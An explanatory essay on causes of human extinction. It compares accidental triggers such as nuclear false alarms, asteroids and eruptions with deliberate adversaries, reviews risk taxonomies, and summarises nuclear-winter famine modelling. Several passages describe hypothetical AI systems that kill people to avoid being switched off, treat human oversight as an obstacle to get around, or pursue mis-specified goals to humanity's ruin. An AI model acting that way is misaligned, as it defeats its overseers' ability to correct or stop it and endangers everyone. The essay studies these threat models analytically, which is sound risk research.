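# Simple Accidents and Intelligent Adversaries as Causes of Human Extinction

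## What are simple triggers, single points of failure and intelligent adversaries?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, either all at once or after a disaster leaves too few survivors for the population to recover. A small academic field that formed in the early 2000s studies how this could happen. The causes it considers include asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some of these could cause extinction without anyone intending it, while others would involve a human or artificial agent working towards it.

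Two cases from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) show the difference. In one, a nuclear power's early-warning system malfunctions and shows an attack that isn't happening. The country's leaders believe they are about to lose everything, so they launch their missiles. Smoke from burning cities dims the Sun for years, harvests fail, and eventually everyone dies, although no one wanted humanity to die out.

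In the other, an AI system learns far faster than its developers expected and becomes a powerful agent with its own goals. Because people might interfere with those goals, for instance by switching the system off, it kills them to prevent this.

A village with enough stored food might outlast the smoke, but it is much less clear that it would survive an agent with a reason to remove it and the ability to find it.

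### How bad is a global catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to humanity worldwide, but researchers have never agreed on how serious the damage must be. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledged that the term has no sharp definition and deliberately left the range between two examples vague. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars is not a global catastrophe, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars is, even if some region escapes it.

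Many events in history have killed more than 10 million people. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, both world wars, the Nazi genocides and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Most of the entries are wars, mass killings and famines under bad or brutal governments, and a few are diseases. The list has no asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions or technical faults. So if the threshold is 10 million deaths, most of the recorded catastrophes were caused by people harming other people. But the people responsible wanted to defeat, rule or destroy particular populations. None of them was trying to cause human extinction, and none came close to causing it.

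A much higher threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that the UN's disaster-risk office helped to commission, traces this threshold to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues. COVID-19 falls far short of it, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all. The 1918 influenza also falls short, since even the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is 5.4 percent of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani do count the Black Death as having passed the threshold. They also describe a proposal to set it at a quarter of the population and require severe disruption of systems such as food supply, so that the term would cover only disasters without historical precedent.

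Sundaram and Mani call the 10-million and one-tenth figures arbitrary, which seems right, since nothing in particular happens when deaths pass 10 percent. They find more meaning in a definition based instead on whether an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system. That definition is closer to what people worry about but much harder to check, and Sundaram and Mani note that it leaves out long-term effects. Their own working definition keeps the one-tenth figure and adds events that change humanity's future course.

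The US Congress described global catastrophic risk without numbers in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act refers to events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, so it covers both accidental and intentional causes without separating them.

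The first federal assessment under the Act brought back a numerical threshold. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the assessment on the health effects of climate change. The assessors noted that there was no accepted threshold, borrowed the figure of a quarter of the population (about 2 billion deaths), and found no published study that suggested a single mass-mortality event of that size. Their threshold was 200 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic used. With the lower threshold, the assessors might well have reached a different answer from the same literature.

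### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The threshold for extinction is less open to argument. One group of survivors that can feed itself, raise children and keep going is enough to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a catastrophe has to kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery to cause extinction.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes futures in which many people are alive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny or a permanent collapse of civilisation. US law is narrower, and the Act defines "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction. The mismatch causes confusion. Under Bostrom's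 definition, a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction can be no higher than their estimate for existential catastrophe, and may be much lower.

Natural pandemics are the clearest example of events that are fairly likely to cause a catastrophe but very unlikely to cause extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and COVID-19 may have killed more than 10 million people about a century later. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path to it. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth, including submarine crews and isolated peoples, and then kill or sterilise almost all of them. The epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas were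 among the worst in human history, killing an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population, but they still left survivors across both continents. ÓhÉigeartaigh does allow that disease could contribute to human extinction alongside other causes, as it did in 3.7 percent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

The arithmetic behind this is short. The chance that a given kind of event causes extinction is

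P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given the catastrophe).

Suppose, hypothetically, that one kind of disaster has a 50 percent chance of striking this century, and one in 100,000 such disasters would kill everyone. It contributes 0.0005 percent to extinction risk. Suppose another kind has only a 1 percent chance of striking but would kill everyone one time in ten. It contributes 0.1 percent, which is two hundred times as much. Ranking the two by how often they cause catastrophes would therefore put them in the wrong order for extinction risk.

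### Simple triggers in complicated systems

A simple trigger is a starting event that needs few steps and no planning to do global damage.

The steps are the separate events that have to happen between the trigger and worldwide harm. A large enough asteroid needs hardly any, because the damage is already global by the time anyone could respond. The false alarm needs a few: a fault sets off the alarm, leaders believe it, they order a launch, and the other side retaliates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word "leverage" for damage that grows enormously in a small number of steps. They think it is more common in technical and social systems designed to concentrate power or control than in nature. Nuclear command is a clear example, since a few people in the right positions can set off destruction that would otherwise take whole armies.

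Without planning, nobody chooses the steps to reach a particular outcome, so the chain is easily broken. If the officer on duty distrusts the alarm, the war doesn't start, because no one is looking for another way to start it. A natural epidemic is also unplanned, but it isn't simple by the definition above. It grows through many moderate steps from one person to the next, and doctors and governments get a chance to interrupt it at each of them.

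Neither size nor likelihood comes into the definition. A ten-kilometre asteroid is a simple trigger, and so is a failed electronic component.

Sundaram and Mani describe how early writers on these risks, many of them worried scientists, tended to describe a single chain of causes, for instance from nuclear war to burning cities to soot in the stratosphere to famine. Later researchers have paid more attention to the networks that such an event would hit and to how one failure sets off the next. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a very simple trigger can start a catastrophe in an enormously complicated system.

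For example, a volcanic eruption much smaller than a super-eruption could have effects far beyond its region if it happened at a "pinch point", where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems of worldwide importance converge close to volcanoes. Sundaram and Mani report a 2021 study, which Mani co-wrote, that looked for these places instead of making the usual assumption that only a super-eruption could do global harm. The trigger would be no more complicated than any other eruption, since the complexity lies in what people have built nearby.

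Sundaram and Mani use a framework from Arnscheidt and colleagues that separates a hazard from the vulnerability it meets and the amplification that follows. In the false-alarm story, the hazard is the faulty warning, the vulnerability is an arsenal that leaders can fire based on a warning alone, and the amplification comes from retaliation, fires, smoke and failed harvests. Separating these parts shows that people could intervene in more than one place. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, and more time to decide would make each one less dangerous.

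Complexity gives a small fault more ways to spread, but also more places where it can stop. Most component failures in most large systems have no serious consequences. Which effect is stronger has to be worked out for each system, and the size of the original fault is a poor guide.

### Single points of failure

A simple trigger has no means of pursuing people one by one. What it can do is disable something that everyone needs.

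A single point of failure is something that a whole system depends on and has no ready substitute for. The term comes from engineering, where it might refer to the one pump without which a factory shuts down. Sunlight is a single point of failure for humanity, because almost all food comes, directly or through animals, from plants that need light, and nobody has another way to light the world's fields. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw huge amounts of soot and fine particles into the atmosphere. These three otherwise unrelated triggers could therefore do their worst damage in the same way, by causing sunlight loss, a drop in the light reaching the ground that lasts months to years.

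The word "ready" in the definition matters because stored food can replace a harvest until it runs out, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some people have several years' worth. Whether something is a single point of failure also depends on the system. Sunlight clearly is one for the system that feeds eight billion people, but it may not be for a few thousand people with full storehouses or a food source that doesn't depend on the year's crops. A failure can therefore make a global catastrophe almost certain even if humanity might survive it.

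### Adversaries, hostile and indifferent

An adversary is an agent that pursues a goal opposed to human survival and adapts to what people do to stop it. A virus that evolves resistance to a drug adapts in a sense, but it isn't an adversary because it has no goal or plan. A genocidal government has goals and plans, but its goals usually require at least its own supporters to survive.

The most familiar kind of adversary acts from malice, like the tyrant, terrorist or lunatic Bostrom imagined creating a doomsday virus. In the same paper, he described a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind) that kills without malice because its makers gave it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a less exotic version,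 in which a highly capable AI system treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around, perhaps alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, and causes extinction out of indifference to human survival.

The machine is an adversary because it can plan. Indifference alone wouldn't make it one, since an asteroid is indifferent too. A system that has a goal and can predict how people will respond to it can plan around their attempts to stop it, looking for another route when they block the first one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that, after a catastrophe, an agent trying to reach everyone can anticipate and counter the survivors' plans for staying alive.

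Some cases are borderline. If a machine ruined the climate as a side effect of some project and then ignored the people who had retreated to shelters, it would be much like an asteroid to them. It would become their adversary once their survival or resistance got in the way of its goal. The AI agent in the opening story is clearly an adversary, because it kills people to prevent them from interfering.

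A single catastrophe can involve both an accident and an adversary, because an accident can start it and an adversary can make it reach everyone. The AI agent's developers never meant to build an agent that would kill people, so that story starts with an accident in the everyday sense and ends with deliberate killing. In the nuclear story, the deliberate part comes first. Bostrom argues that the large arsenals states deliberately build and keep on hair-trigger alert carry an unavoidable risk of accidental war. He adds that a state can even gain an advantage by making its own control systems risky on purpose, since a threat that could go off by chance is harder for an opponent to ignore.

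People can avoid extinction by preventing a catastrophe, by responding before it spreads worldwide, or by being resilient enough that some survive and recover. A simple accident may get past the first two defences quite easily, since it can happen without anyone trying to cause it and can leave almost no time to react. An intelligent adversary has to acquire the means to cause a catastrophe and avoid being stopped, but it can keep working against any survivors. The threat that is likelier to cause a global catastrophe may therefore not be the one that is likelier to kill everyone.

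## How do classifications of global catastrophe separate accidents from adversaries?

Some classifications of global threats sort them by outcome and others by the systems that fail, but neither kind separates accidents from adversaries very well. A third kind, which follows a catastrophe from its start to the last survivor, separates them much better.

### Sorting by outcome

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divided existential risks into four groups, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into the far more capable beings that Bostrom calls posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

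Bostrom's definition of a bang covers both accidents and deliberate acts, so his list of bangs includes both an asteroid impact and a malicious release of self-replicating robots. He put accidental and deliberate nuclear war under one heading, did the same with engineered viruses, and separated the two kinds of cause only for nanotechnology. In his rough ranking by probability, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and accidental misuse came sixth, because engineers could guard against accidents, for instance by keeping the robots in sealed environments. He warned that the distinction can blur even for nanotechnology, since an arms race might push people to take risks that no careful engineer would accept.

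Sorting by outcome also separates catastrophes with the same cause. A badly programmed superintelligence counts as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Bostrom classes hostile aliens as a whimper because he imagined them attacking a future civilisation so large that conquering it would take a very long time. This puts a deliberate enemy in the same group as a slow evolutionary drift away from human values.

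This approach works for listing the ways humanity could lose its future, but it is much less useful to someone trying to prevent them. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office, similarly argues that many classifications focus on the end state and that researchers should pay more attention to how a hazard escalates.

One survey asked experts about an official list of 302 hazards and used 254 responses to identify ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten include volcanic gases, nuclear winter, armed conflict between states and harmful algal blooms. All 26 respondents who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could escalate, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. These numbers are small, and the experts judged only whether escalation was possible. The list doesn't separate accidents from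 adversaries, since its single entry for "Deadly pandemics" covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

### Sorting by what breaks

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed describing each scenario by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads worldwide, and how people fail to prevent or limit it.

A critical system is anything whose disruption past some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to food supply and health care. Damage can spread through natural channels such as winds and ocean currents, through human-built networks such as air travel and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. These mechanisms often combine, as when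 air travel spreads a virus in a modern pandemic.

The human failures range from one person's short-sightedness to the breakdown of international cooperation. Avin and colleagues use the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller-scale example. The Japanese authorities who supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and the tsunami exposed this conflict of interest.

A large asteroid shows how the three descriptions fit together. The critical system is the global food system, which fails because dust blocks the light that crops need. The spread mechanism is the atmosphere, which carries the dust around the world. The failure is that nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, perhaps because governments thought only about the next few years or couldn't agree on who should pay. Any one of deflecting the asteroid, keeping the dust from spreading, or growing enough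 food without sunlight might prevent a global catastrophe.

Avin and colleagues then placed eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, where asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war are again grouped under loss of sunlight. A second grid shows where six possible remedies would help. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each address one of these three threats, but producing food without photosynthesis would help after any of them. In *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, Jehn (2025) likewise identifies the food system as the one that many of these scenarios threaten.

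The grid doesn't record intent. The same pathogen would damage the same systems and spread in the same way whether a careless hobbyist or a terrorist released it. The third description could separate the two cases in principle, and Avin and colleagues note that a pandemic caused by neglecting veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one caused by a laboratory escape. But they left this description out of the grid because it would split every scenario into many smaller ones.

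Leaving out intent does little harm when classifying a disaster that nobody directs. Dust blocks sunlight whatever put it in the air, and stored food is just as useful afterwards. An adversary is harder to place on a grid like this, because it can choose which system to attack and switch to another if people protect the first.

### Sorting by how people could have stopped it

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by why humanity's defences would fail, whichever system was under attack. They give each risk a label for each of three defence layers: its origin (how it gets past prevention), its scaling (how it becomes global despite the response) and its endgame (how it overcomes humanity's resilience).

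Global catastrophic risks fall into seven classes by origin. Natural risks, such as an asteroid, involve no people. The other six classes differ in how many people it takes to cause the harm and in what those people know and want.

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| **They don't know about the harm** | Unseen: a physics experiment with an unknown danger | Latent: burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on climate |
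| **They know it could happen but don't intend it** | Accident: a system fault that starts a nuclear war | Commons: countries that understand global warming but fail to act together |
| **They intend harm** | Malicious: an extreme form of terrorism | Conflict: a war or genocide |

The line between few and many falls somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million people. Its exact position rarely matters, because most plausible risks require either far fewer people (a company or a military unit) or far more (the population of a major power). The people behind a malicious risk must intend harm, but they needn't intend human extinction. In most conflicts, the harm is a means to some other end.

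"Accident" here refers only to dangers that the people involved knew about, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. If a physics experiment destroyed the world in a way that no one had imagined, most people would call that an accident, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call it unseen.

The scaling classification starts from the moment when people could first react. A risk is "large" if the damage is already enormous by then, as with an asteroid. Otherwise it has to grow, either in a few big steps (leverage) or in many moderate ones (a cascade). Leverage can turn a natural event into a technological disaster, as when the tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant. People may miss their chances to interrupt a cascade if it makes cooperation harder, goes unnoticed for a long time, or moves too fast for their institutions to respond.

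The endgame has five classes, and three of them kill people directly:

- A ubiquity risk is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be, like a deadly burst of gamma rays that hits the whole planet.
- A vector risk goes wherever people go because they carry it with them, like an infectious disease.
- An agency risk reaches everyone because somebody is deliberately trying to reach everyone.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for the third class by elimination. Something that is neither everywhere already nor carried by people could reach everyone by chance only through extraordinarily bad luck. They set that possibility aside as too unlikely, which leaves only a deliberate effort.

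The other two classes are indirect. A habitat risk makes the environment unable to support human life, for instance by preventing harvests for many years. A capability risk takes away something a society needs for long-term survival, such as the ability to adapt to change, and extinction might follow only hundreds or thousands of years later. A catastrophe that killed 99.9999 percent of people would technically be indirect too, because about 8,000 of today's eight billion would still be alive. But it would need a way to reach almost everyone, so the direct classes would still be relevant.

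Because a risk has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, its probability of doing so is

p = c × g × e.

Here p is the probability that a particular risk causes human extinction by some date, such as 2100. The first factor, c, is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The second, g, is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global. The third, e, is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Multiplying c by g gives the probability of a global catastrophe, so this is the earlier formula with its first factor split in two.

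Halving any one factor halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how hard it would be to halve each factor, instead of how many percentage points people could cut from it. Lowering c by 0.1, for example, lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which is very little if the other two defences are strong. With a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and people can do little to lower it. It makes more sense to work on c, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and on e, by securing food.

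The formula doesn't require the three defences to fail independently. An AI system that could defeat every attempt to contain it would probably also be good at finding survivors. So e should be the chance of extinction once containment has failed, which could be much higher than a general estimate of the chance that a disaster kills everyone.

The formula covers one risk at a time, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled how risks or defences affect each other. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also hinder a terrorist.

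### The false alarm and the AI agent

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their labels to five examples.

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| False alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| Conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
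| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| AI agent emerges unexpectedly and kills people to prevent interference | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The false alarm and the AI agent both reach global scale through a small change that has very large effects, a launch order in the first case and an improvement to an algorithm in the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that the AI case could instead be a very fast cascade.

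The war and the AI case also start in similar ways, since nobody in either wants a catastrophe, but they differ in what people know. Governments know that warning systems can fail, so a war that begins with such a failure is an accident even in the narrow sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI case unseen because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave like this.

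That label dates from 2020 and can go out of date. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine several ways AI could contribute to extinction and argue that none requires a conscious or hostile machine. A developer who took such warnings seriously and went ahead anyway would be running an accident risk. This would change only the first label, because the agent would still be trying to kill everyone.

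The two scenarios differ most in their final stage. After the false alarm, people die because they can't grow food, and the smoke stays in the sky just as long even if some of them find another way to eat. The AI agent would have a reason to keep attacking as long as any survivors could interfere with it.

People could create a misaligned AI unintentionally, and it could then act as an adversary. The resulting catastrophe would be an accident in how it started and an attack in how it reached everyone, so a classification can use both terms.

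The engineered pandemic has the opposite pattern, with a malicious origin but an endgame of vector rather than agency. The terrorists intend harm, but after the release infected people spread the disease, and nobody steers it towards submarine crews or remote islands. If the terrorists then hunted down the people whom the disease had missed, the endgame would become agency too.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use intent alone to classify ways in which AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill led to the deaths and, if so, whether it was a state's, an institution's, an individual's or the AI's own. An intent to kill some people is enough, even if no one wanted everybody dead, much as the law can treat a bystander's death as murder when the killer was aiming at someone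 else.

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, rival states program drone fleets to retaliate automatically whenever an opponent crosses a line. Each response triggers a bigger one until the fighting has killed almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional killing by states. By the same rule, the false-alarm war would be intentional, since leaders who launch nuclear missiles mean to kill people, and so would the AI agent's killings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard both of those catastrophes as unintended in origin.

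The two papers don't contradict each other, because intending to kill is different from intending to start a catastrophe or to leave no survivors. The intent to leave no survivors seems to matter most for extinction. Leaders who want to destroy an enemy country, for example, have no obvious reason to seek out survivors in distant places such as Patagonia.

Even Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional killing includes some killing that seems intentional. In it, an economy run by and for machines gradually replaces farmland with solar panels, and people starve as a side effect. But when some people protest violently, the machines kill the protesters "as pests".

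*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic risks that no single actor intended. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into any one category. This may be partly because a single label has to describe both how a risk begins and what happens later.

### Inventions that destroy by surprise or by being easy to use

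Seventeen years after his first classification, Bostrom classified the causes of global catastrophe in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, so most of the catastrophes he covers might fall well short of extinction.

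One of Bostrom's types, Type-0, is a technology whose hidden danger causes devastation. The history of nuclear weapons shows how this might happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that a bomb in a test called Castle Bravo would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It exploded with a force of 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the ingredients would play no part. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one.

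He then imagines that they had got the earlier one wrong, and that the first test had ended all life on Earth. Rivalry could have contributed even to this apparent accident, which no one would have wanted. If the scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

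For this reason, Bostrom limits Type-0 to cases of bad luck, where people would have used the technology even if they had all cooperated. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, and he thinks the danger is more likely to come from a hidden flaw in their analysis than from the tiny chance they calculated.

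The other relevant type, Type-1, is a technology that makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people would never use one, but in a large enough population a few always would, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or even curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Torres, another writer on existential risk, has sorted such people into types.

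A Type-1 technology can devastate civilisation in two ways. It may make enormous damage moderately easy, so that one successful group is enough. Or it may make moderate damage, such as destroying a city, so easy that hundreds of people each do it separately. In the second case the attackers are malicious, but none of them is planning to end civilisation. A man who blows up his own city out of revenge is an adversary to the people who live there, but he isn't trying to cause human extinction.

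Bostrom's two types separate accidents from malice by how a catastrophe starts, but they don't cover what would happen to any survivors. An unexpected result in a physics experiment could destroy the planet at once, while hundreds of deliberate attacks on cities could leave many people alive in the countryside.

### Shared remedies and unknown odds

Classifications are useful for finding remedies that work against more than one threat, such as food that doesn't need sunlight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest another, restricting access to dangerous information, which could stop many malicious groups whichever system they planned to attack. Liu, Lauta and Maas have widened the search for weak points to include gradual and combined failures.

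Classifying threats doesn't establish how likely they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' labels allow 105 combinations (seven origins, three kinds of scaling and five endgames), but their scheme doesn't indicate how probable any of these are. Bostrom ranked his bangs by probability, but he based the order on his own judgement and offered it mainly as a starting point for discussion. Avin and colleagues state that complex risks of human origin are far more likely than natural hazards to cause a severe global catastrophe, but they support this with an earlier book by Martin Rees, one of their co-authors, rather than with their grid.

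A detailed scenario can also make a threat seem more probable than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an AI catastrophe into four stages: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. They warn that evidence for one stage doesn't necessarily support the whole sequence, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

Avin and colleagues also caution that a remedy which helps against several risks isn't automatically the best one to fund, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk matter too. They colour a cell in their grid red when three or more of their eight scenarios fall into it, however improbable those scenarios are.

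## What would several years without normal sunlight do to people?

An asteroid impact can block sunlight with rock dust, a volcanic eruption with droplets of sulphuric acid (sulphate), and a nuclear war with soot from burning cities. How many people would starve depends on how much of this material gets above the weather, how long it stays there, and what people can find to eat in the meantime.

### Getting above the rain

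Weather happens in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, which is about 9 km deep near the poles and 15 km or more in the tropics. Rain and snow wash most smoke and dust out of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, above it, extends to about 50 km. Air there gets warmer with height, so it hardly mixes up and down, and rain doesn't clean it. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, particles can stay in the stratosphere for years. A slow circulation that takes about three years to turn over carries them around the world.

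A large volcanic eruption drives sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into sulphate over several weeks. A large asteroid throws crushed and vaporised rock even higher, and adds sulphate if it hits rock that contains sulphur.

Soot is harder to get into the stratosphere because it starts at ground level. The fire has to be intense enough to push smoke to the top of the troposphere, but sunlight can then lift the soot much of the remaining way. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues simulated smoke from burning subtropical cities and found that solar heating lifted it high into the stratosphere.

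Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 each produced between 300,000 and 1 million tonnes of smoke, which the Sun heated and lifted into the stratosphere. The smoke travelled around the world and lasted for many months. These fires are good evidence that sunlight can lift smoke this way, but only about 2 percent of their smoke was soot. The smallest war scenario that modellers commonly use has 5 million tonnes of soot, at least 250 times as much as any of these fires produced.

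Sulphate reflects sunlight and absorbs much less of it than soot, so it doesn't rise as soot does, and most of it falls out within two or three years. Coarse rock dust falls much sooner. The finest dust may stay up for years, though researchers disagree about how much of it a large impact would produce.

### Tambora and Chicxulub

Tambora, a volcano in Indonesia, erupted in April 1815 and released roughly 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The world cooled by about half a degree Celsius, but the cooling was uneven, and in some places it came in the middle of the growing season. New England and western Europe had a "year without a summer" in 1816. In New England, crops failed, farmers sold animals they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously refused. Tens of thousands died on the islands near the volcano, many from hunger, and there was famine in several other countries,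 but humanity as a whole was never in danger.

The extreme case is the impact of an asteroid about 10 km wide at Chicxulub, in what is now Mexico, 66 million years ago. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. The impact sent up dust and sulphate, and fires added soot. Researchers still argue about which of the three did the most damage. In several simulations, photosynthesis stops almost everywhere for a year or more.

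| Event | Particles | Amount | Greatest cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambora, 1815 | Sulphate | About 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide | About 0.5 °C worldwide | 2 to 3 years |
| Small nuclear war (model) | Soot | 5 million tonnes | 1.5 °C over cropland | About a decade |
| US-Russia nuclear war (model) | Soot | 150 million tonnes | 14.8 °C over cropland | More than a decade |
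| Chicxulub (reconstruction) | Dust, sulphate and soot | Billions of tonnes | Well over 10 °C worldwide in several simulations | Years to decades |

Only the first row describes something people have lived through. If the models are right, soot is far more dangerous than the same weight of sulphate. Soot weighing a twelfth as much as Tambora's gas would cause roughly three times as much cooling, which would last several times as long. A nuclear war could therefore have effects like those of a much larger eruption than the amount of smoke suggests.

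### From less light to less food

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University published the most complete estimate so far of how soot would affect the food supply. They ran six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, through a climate model. They then fed the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), and the ocean conditions into a model of the world's sea fisheries.

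Five million tonnes of soot would reduce the sunlight reaching cropland by 10 watts per square metre, and 150 million tonnes would reduce it by 130, roughly three-quarters of the normal amount. The cold would be worst within one or two years and last for more than ten. For comparison, the global average temperature in the last ice age was about 5 °C lower than now, though land cools more than the oceans do. Coupe and colleagues (2019) modelled the climate after the largest of these wars in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*.

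A colder surface evaporates less water, so less rain falls, especially in the summer monsoons. The National Academies committee expects rainfall to change within two weeks. In an earlier simulation by Robock's group, 150 million tonnes of soot cut global rainfall by about 45 percent.

In the dark and cold, crops photosynthesise less and ripen later, and in many northern regions the growing season becomes too short for them to ripen at all. The Rutgers-led team found that with 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from their four crops would fall by 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes the loss would reach 50 percent, and with 150 million tonnes it would reach about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Even the 7 percent drop would be larger than any since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began keeping records in 1961.

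Food production falls less in the sea than on land, because water cools slowly. The growth of plankton, on which fish ultimately depend, falls by 3 percent in the mildest scenario and 37 percent in the worst. Stronger mixing of the water may also bring extra nutrients to the surface for a time. But wild sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's calories, so even a large increase in fishing would replace very little of the lost grain.

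Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects the surface from ultraviolet light. In a large war, the smoke would block much of that light at first, and the danger would grow as the smoke cleared. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, including a 2025 run with updated chemistry, to estimate extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Cancer would kill much more slowly than hunger, but ultraviolet light can also harm crops, and the 2022 food estimates don't include that damage.

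### Two billion deaths, or five

In the 1980s, SCOPE's *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, part of an international scientific project, studied 15 countries with about 63 percent of the world's people. It concluded that food problems might cause more deaths than anything else in a nuclear war. The Rutgers-led team later estimated these deaths for the whole world.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food at end of Year 2 | Share of population without food |
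|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 × 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 × 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 × 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 × 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 × 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

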